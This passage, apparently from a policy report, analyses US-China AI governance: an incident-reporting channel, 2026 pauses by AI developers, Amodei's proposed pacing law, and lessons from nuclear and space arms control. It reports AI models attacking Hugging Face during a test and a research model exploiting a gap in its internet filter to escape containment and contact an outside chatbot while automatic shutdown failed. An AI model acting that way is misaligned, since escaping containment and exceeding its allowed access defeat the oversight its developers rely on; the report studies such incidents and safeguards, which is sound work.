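In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, call for "a habit of talking". The paper appeared before the White House published its text, and it notes that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The record of the older US-Chinese lines supports the recommendation, because those lines failed when officials did not answer, and routine contact could help with that more than better equipment could.

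Critics can object that such a channel may give false reassurance, because a government might take silence as evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a serious AI incident in China in a given year. If China would report nine out of ten incidents, a year without a report should lower Washington's estimate to about 2 percent (0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.8)). Now suppose the developer has an 80 percent chance of noticing an incident and a 50 percent chance of telling its government about one it notices, and the government has a 50 percent chance of passing the news on. China would then report only one incident in five, and a year without a report should lower the estimate only to about 17 percent. If Washington assumed the first reporting rate when the second was correct, it would underestimate the chance of an incident by a factor of about seven.

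A false message could do more harm than silence. A government that had attacked on purpose could call the attack an accident to delay the other side's response, much as Brezhnev gave Carter a false account of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The objection is strongest for incidents inside a laboratory, which no outsider can see. It is weaker when a model has entered the other country's systems, because the victim can compare the message with its own records. The Incidents at Sea agreement had a similar advantage, since both navies had usually been present and could compare what they saw. But the victim's records may confirm only when and where the model entered, not that the developer's government was uninvolved.

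This suggests that the two countries should start with intrusions into each other's systems, where a message is easiest to check and a misunderstanding is most dangerous. That would also fit the advice of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, to begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The two sides could add internal incidents later, once each had seen how the other reports.

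The two governments could also practise on incidents that are already public. Officials on both sides could take the Australian case, write the message they would have wanted to receive, and time how long the message takes to reach someone with the authority to reply. Regular drills like this would be less frequent than the hotline's hourly messages but more demanding, because they would test the officials as well as the line.

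## Pauses and pacing rules by AI developers

In 2026 some US companies slowed parts of their own AI work, though neither the US nor the Chinese government had required it. These pauses resemble the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, because each company could end its pause at will. Most of the pauses also covered work inside the company's own data centres, where a foreign government could not see whether the work had stopped.

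### From the employees' letter to Anthropic's delay

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its main request, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was for the US government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

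OpenAI paused first, after its models attacked Hugging Face during a test. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new rules that came with the halt. Monitoring software was to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff then had to stop the run unless they could establish that the alarm was false within another 30 minutes.

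The rules failed a month later. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and used it to contact an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It made this public about five days after the pause began.

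In November, OpenAI described its later safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That does not include the time needed to notice a problem, which was up to 15 minutes in September. A model must also pass one review before staff may use it and another before release.

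In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building stronger models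 to safety projects.

Anthropic also promised, "as an experiment", that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable.

### What outsiders could check

| Promise | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Nothing directly |
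| OpenAI trains without live internet access | Open-ended | Only a failure that reaches an outside system |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days per model | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Whether a new model is on sale |

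The pause in releases is the easiest to monitor because, like the pledge not to destroy satellites with missiles, it covers a publicly visible act. It also leaves Anthropic free to use its strongest models internally.

Satellites and power records would not reveal the other pauses, because a company that postpones one training run can use the same chips for other work. The 14-day wait is even harder to observe, because an outsider would need to know when training ended and what the model did afterwards.

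Anthropic has a partial answer in its embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company with roughly an employee's access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. They could confirm that pretraining had not started, but Chinese officials would still have to trust people who work inside an American company with its permission.

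A promise that outsiders can verify may also be short-lived. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### How much time the pauses buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group simulates how AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, adds a restriction, and measures how far certain milestones move. The simulated outcomes vary widely.

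Delaying only the pretraining run has little effect because research continues, and the run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic has learned in the meantime. Soviet scientists likewise kept preparing tests during the moratorium. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even several times its estimate would be far below six weeks.

A waiting period has a greater effect because it applies again with every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's simulation to estimate how long it would delay superintelligence. The other estimates in the table are Lifland's.

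| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for 60 days |

The two sets of results agree fairly well, but both depend on the same simulation, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

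In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six such waits add up to 12 weeks. The simulated delay is less than half as long, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All of these delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei himself wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk.

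If these estimates are right, Chinese officials who could fully verify the six-week delay would have almost no reason to change their forecast of how capable American models will be in a year.

### What Amodei's proposed law would show a rival

Amodei wants Congress to turn this kind of restraint into law. His outline has five principles.

| Principle | What the law would require | What a foreign government could see |
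|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Serious incidents, which companies would have to disclose publicly |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or organisations they license | Results, if the testers publish them |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders | Reports, if the evaluators publish them |
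| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors | Nothing, unless someone announces when each wait begins and ends |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety | Decisions to block a model, if the process is public |

Only the disclosure of incidents would certainly be visible abroad. But a statute would also make American companies easier to predict, because Chinese officials could read it and a company could not drop it as Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment. If the law also required evaluators to publish the dates of each waiting period, a foreign government would know when a new model could begin to speed up research.

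A rival would find it harder to predict how a US agency would apply the capability threshold than when a 60-day wait would end, because the agency would have to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but expects disputes over its judgments, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In one example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI research by about a year. A foreign government could follow the published shares, but it would have to trust the auditor or find a way to check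 the company's records.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this useful but easy to manipulate. For example, a developer could train a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text worse and so stay within the limit, but it could still be extremely capable.

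### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. A large developer can afford evaluators, audits and idle models more easily than a small competitor can.

Karpf (2026) raises a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but as a supporter of regulation. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company winning the race.

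Amodei's proposal partly answers both objections. Public agencies and outside evaluators would make the decisions, and most of the duties would fall on Anthropic itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should usually be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking lenient rules would normally ask for the opposite. The proposal is an outline and lacks the details needed to judge whether small developers would bear too much of the cost.

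The antitrust objection is that competitors are not allowed to agree to hold back their products. In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

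Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The dispute makes companies less predictable to one another, and so to foreign governments. A company can safely announce its own pause, but it takes a legal risk if it makes the pause conditional on a competitor's. In a trust dilemma, that condition makes restraint attractive. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than coordinating with one another.

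### The fear of helping China

Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of most office work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the delay would use up roughly 30 to 80 percent of the American lead.

Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they train some models on the answers of stronger American ones and could steal American models or algorithms. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. The reply is plausible, but its strength depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying, and that reliance could shrink if China caught up.

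Amodei proposes continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. The restrictions would protect the American lead, but Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States was preserving its advantage rather than showing restraint.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about what a domestic slowdown can achieve. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. The pause could show this only if Chinese officials could tell it was real.

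China gave no sign of joining the September slowdown. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters, none of whom leads a Chinese company. It sums up the governments' response as "Washington and Beijing pass". Xi's call in November for human control of AI did not commit any Chinese developer to a delay.

### Whether a state could vouch for its companies

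Space law makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. The nearest American counterpart for AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Because the commitments are voluntary, Washington could tell Beijing what the companies had promised but could not guarantee that they would keep those promises.

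The US government has more power over releases than over training runs. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. It also reviews models before release, but the review is voluntary and its details are secret, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The government could therefore promise with some confidence that a model would stay off the market. To give the same assurance about a training run, it would need the legal power to stop the run and inspectors who could check that it had stopped.

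Amodei's law would provide both. An American agency could then tell China, through the planned incident channel, that a named company would not start pretraining before a certain date. If the company started early, evaluators would know and the agency could intervene. But China would depend on the agency to admit the breach. By contrast, other countries can detect a rocket launch themselves, so a government that vouched falsely for a space company would risk exposure.

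Under the space treaty, a victim's government can also claim compensation for damage from the state that launched the object. Amodei would instead keep AI companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. If an American model damaged a Chinese power company's network, the power company would probably have to sue the developer, and Washington would have less financial reason to supervise that developer closely.

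The Chinese government would also have to vouch for its developers, and the US government might find China's assurances harder to check than China would find American ones. Employees of American developers publish open letters, and outside evaluators already work inside at least one American laboratory. The more open side was also easier to observe during the 1958 nuclear test moratorium.

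## What carries over to AI and what does not

Nuclear and space agreements made rivals most predictable when states could observe each other's violations directly and had little to gain from committing them. Few of the AI arrangements meet both conditions.

| Case | What it limits or discloses | How visible that is | Who has to cooperate | What a violator gains | How fast others can respond | Result |
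|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1958 and Test Ban Treaty of 1963 | Nuclear tests; after 1963, all except underground ones | Visible from abroad, except underground | Three governments | Little that underground tests could not supply | Two weeks in 1961 | Moratorium collapsed; no clear violation of the treaty |
| 150-kiloton limit | Size of underground tests | Explosion visible, yield uncertain | Two governments | Data on larger warheads | At their own next test | Years of accusations, then joint measurements |
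| CTBT | All nuclear explosions | Visible above about 500 tons | 44 named states | Some design data from small tests | Six months or more for a US test | Not in force, but only North Korea is known to have tested since 1998 |
| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Launches visible, payloads not | Mainly two superpowers | Little in 1967 | At once, with existing missiles | No known nuclear weapon in orbit |
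| Anti-satellite pledge and the dispute over Sputnik-S | Destructive missile tests | Debris visible, payloads not | Each state alone | Practice; with a nuclear weapon, a threat to thousands of satellites | Perhaps too late once a weapon is in orbit | No destructive test since 2021; dispute unresolved |
| AI training runs | Large runs, declared in advance | Buildings visible, computing not | Two governments, chip makers and AI companies | Possibly a decisive lead | Within weeks, or too late | Only a proposal |
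| AI principles | Human control over nuclear use | Hardly visible | Two governments | Faster reactions in a crisis | Perhaps not before a launch | A statement without checks |
| AI incident channel | News of incidents | Often visible only to the developer | Two governments and their developers | Time to hide a failure or an attack | Within hours, if a message comes | Agreed, but with no defined trigger |
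| Company pauses | Training and release of models | Releases visible, training not | Each company alone | A few days' progress, by one estimate | At once, by ending their own pauses | Short pauses, with no sign of any in China |

Visibility alone does not explain these results. In 1967 the United States could not see inside a Soviet satellite, just as it cannot see today what a Chinese data centre is computing. It accepted the ban anyway, because a few hidden bombs would not have changed the military balance. A hidden AI model might change that balance, and a government that learned of a rival's model only once it was finished might also need many months to build one as capable.

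### How proof of compliance can endanger a state

Rivals could save money by agreeing to limit their arms, yet they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access, but that the inspectors may also learn how to attack it. In the paper's theory, this risk is the obstacle to agreement, and the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat, is incomplete.

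In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of the effort. *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheater loses if the effort succeeds or comes to light. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, a state keeps the agreement if:

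[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If the effort has a 10 percent chance of success, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitors need at least a 44 percent chance of detecting the effort. If better technology raises the chance of success to 15 percent, they need a 76 percent chance of detecting it.

Openness also has an upper limit. Beyond some point, the inspecting government learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Suppose that point comes when inspectors have enough access to give them a 60 percent chance of detecting the secret effort. The two states can then agree while the effort has a 10 percent chance of success, but not once it has a 15 percent chance.

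Iraq is the starkest of their cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it obstructed inspectors who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear the visits. US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

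Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not agree to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. Khrushchev had a similar fear about Soviet missiles.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the danger. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept them in its own factories, so the two sides settled on more limited inspections. US experts also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

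Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods and weapons, and the theory fits all of them. They note that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that fear of inspections caused all of the spending. They also treat domestic opposition to arms control largely as a result of this fear. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes the argument in her latest book that a change of leader or social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes an agreement possible.

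### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

In work that Daley applies to AI, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how much inspections reveal about a technology depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how closely it is tied to other military and commercial activities. A missile silo is easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets.

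Early satellites had few uses, and US intelligence could usually tell what they were for. By the 1970s, satellites were harder to control because military and civilian spacecraft were harder to tell apart, and armed forces and businesses relied on them for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which the United States considered a civilian vehicle.

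| | What outsiders can tell from a distance | What inspectors might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | Large ones stand out; the smallest resemble permitted experiments | Weapon designs |
| Satellites | Orbit and movements, but not always the purpose | What spy satellites can do |
| Data centres | Size and power use, but not what the chips compute | Model designs, customers' data and military work |

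Explosions are the easiest of the three to control, because a large one has no everyday purpose and usually takes place at a remote site. A data centre is as easy to find as a missile silo, but, as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell whether its use is civilian or military. According to Daley, monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Limits on the finished model would be harder still to verify, since an army and a hospital could use copies of the same file.

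Governments can avoid some of this difficulty by regulating conduct that others can observe, such as breaking into a foreign network or destroying a satellite. But they then learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

Coe and Vaynman expect three things to ease the conflict between proving compliance and protecting security: a neutral monitor, better remote sensing, and more open societies. Each would help only partly with AI. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that would serve as the monitor, but Iraq's experience shows why a government might fear that spies had infiltrated it. Better satellite images would still not show what chips are computing. American laboratories are more open than Chinese ones, so the two governments would gain different amounts from the same inspections.

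### Daley's feedback argument

Daley thinks these difficulties would worsen one another in AI. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying.

AI could increase the risk that monitoring exposes secrets. Software that spots a forbidden training run in a set of chip records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival can keep the records and search them again years later with better software. Stronger monitoring may therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

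Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that monitoring equipment should reveal whether a country kept the rule and as little else as possible, and that the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a state. Daley also wants mutually trusted experts to test possible ways of cheating, so that critics can't treat every imaginable trick as a reason to reject the agreement.

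The nuclear record shows that this cycle is not inevitable. Better earthquake data helped narrow the dispute over test-ban inspections in the early 1960s. In 1987 and 1990, inspectors could enter sensitive places because they had equipment that could settle a narrow question. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a neutron detector that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Whether a training run crossed a compute threshold is a similarly narrow question, but no existing device can settle it reliably if a government is determined to cheat.

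### Whether a lead would last

A country that expected a decisive and lasting lead in AI would have little reason to join the exchange of warnings that Daley describes.

The best reply is that a leader cannot know how long its lead will last. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls that some US policymakers expected to keep their monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely. Soviet spies learned secrets of the American project, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Toby Ord concluded from this that important AI ideas would also leak, even under similar security, and that rivals would stay close behind.

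How convincing this is depends on what a lead is worth. Suppose that by exchanging warnings, the leader loses 10 units if its lead would have been decisive, and gains 4 by avoiding later surprises if the lead would have faded. If *r* is the probability of a decisive lead, the leader benefits on average when 4(1 − *r*) is greater than 10*r*, or when *r* is below about 29 percent. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, *r* must be below about 4 percent.

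A government that expects superintelligence soon would therefore need to be almost certain that its lead would fade. The nuclear precedent may not persuade it, because a superintelligent system might be able to sabotage rival projects, which the United States could not do with its bomb without going to war. *The Manhattan Trap* may be more persuasive because it argues that the danger of losing control of the system makes winning less attractive.

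In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could reach an agreement however tempting it was to cheat, if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying. The laggard could reward the leader's restraint with concessions, which Daley's exchange of warnings does not include, and both would save the cost of the race. But the concessions would have to be comparable in value to a decisive lead, and the leader would have to believe that they would continue.

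A country that is behind may also refuse an agreement that would keep it there. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve US dominance. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Near-equality may therefore help states reach an agreement, but in the model by Roussel and colleagues, two fearful governments are also most likely to race when they are nearly equal.

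### Private companies and fast change

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, as summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, see three reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons: private companies lead its development, its products are digital, and it may change substantially before negotiations finish. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, the political scientist Eoin McNamara (2024) notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after nuclear weapons appeared.

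Private ownership may make inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman expect visits to civilian companies to expose fewer military secrets than visits to weapons factories or bases. But this advantage shrinks when AI companies take on military work, and Fujimoto and Benz list several partnerships between AI developers and defence contractors. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can accept strong inspection powers over a technology with many civilian uses. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the convention's members cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which another state can request at short notice. The organisation's council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Under the comprehensive test ban, an inspection could go ahead only if that treaty's council voted for it.

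The speed of AI is a more serious problem, but not every agreement takes decades. Negotiators finished the text of the Test Ban Treaty in ten days, though they had five years of earlier talks to draw on. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures. McNamara recommends graduated reciprocation, a Cold War idea in which one power takes a voluntary step to reduce risk and keeps urging others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first. But a European pause would give Washington and Beijing little reason to slow down, because neither sees Europe as its main competitor. China also gave no sign of following the American companies that paused in 2026, which have a better claim than Europe to be leaders.

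An agreement also has to be updated as technology changes. Wasil and colleagues find that the treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals was hard to apply to hypersonic weapons. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, must approve every change unanimously, and Russia has blocked updates. A compute threshold would need updating far more often. The United States and China could schedule a review every few months and agree that the old threshold lapses if they can't settle on a new one. Neither could then keep an outdated threshold in place by refusing to discuss it.

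### What undetected cheating does to a limit

Critics of a pause in AI development argue that a limit is useless if a country can break it unnoticed. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of verification, and its history supports their argument. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991, with more than 50,000 employees. It produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned its true extent only after a scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Any government that took Soviet membership of the convention as evidence of restraint was worse at predicting Soviet conduct than one that ignored that membership.

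In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The US ambassador said that a cheater could still hide significant work at sites it did not have to declare. US officials also feared that inspectors' visits would expose companies' secrets.

But imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a 44 percent chance of detection was enough. Before the Second World War, the British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss slightly oversized warships, because it expected them to notice any large excess.

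The argument that imperfect monitoring can be good enough is weaker for AI than for nuclear testing. A state that wanted to improve its nuclear weapons through secret tests would usually need several, and its rival might detect any of them. An AI developer might need only one hidden training run, after which it could copy the model as often as it liked. Monitors would therefore need a much better chance of catching a single violation.

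A government also has to act on what it detects. NIPP (2026), a US defence research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The American response to the Soviet orbital missile in 1967 fits this description, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit on evidence that later proved weak. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach and how to respond, as in Daley's model agreement, would reduce the risk of both ignoring violations and accusing a rival on weak evidence.

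### How researchers use the precedents

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts that mentioned artificial intelligence alongside terms such as "arms control", then followed up their references. Each work had to focus mainly on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

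Hatz sorted comparisons between AI and nuclear technology into four areas: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Many who make these comparisons acknowledge that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely private, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can still be useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows what has failed before, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

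The review shows well how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but it cannot show whether the comparison leads to better policy. Its inclusion criteria favoured people who already thought nuclear history worth studying and excluded critics who dismissed it briefly. Most of the proposals have not yet been tested in practice.

Vermeer, at the RAND Corporation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks nuclear controls are a useful model if AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most rules to the private sector, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering, in which scientists and trusted institutions agreed on common rules.

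Training a frontier AI model now takes a huge data centre, but anyone who obtains a copy can run it with far less equipment. US export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption software, and Vermeer expects similar trouble with AI models that developers publish openly. Monitoring large training runs could therefore give warning of a new model without preventing its later spread.

Genetic engineering also offers a precedent for the company pauses. In the 1970s, researchers widely observed a moratorium on certain experiments while they worked out safety rules. They were a fairly small group and largely agreed on the risks. In 2023, by contrast, AI developers ignored a public call for a pause, including many who had signed it. Vermeer thought a serious incident might change this. OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed such an incident, the attack on Hugging Face, but the pause was short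 and partial.

Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. They conclude that verification is essential, but that inspectors usually depend on governments to punish violations. After inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons, Russia protected it from punishment in the UN Security Council. They also find that successful organisations reward their members, for example by helping them use nuclear energy or chemistry peacefully. A similar offer might persuade countries without advanced AI to join an agreement, but it would matter much less to the United States and China, which can build the technology themselves.
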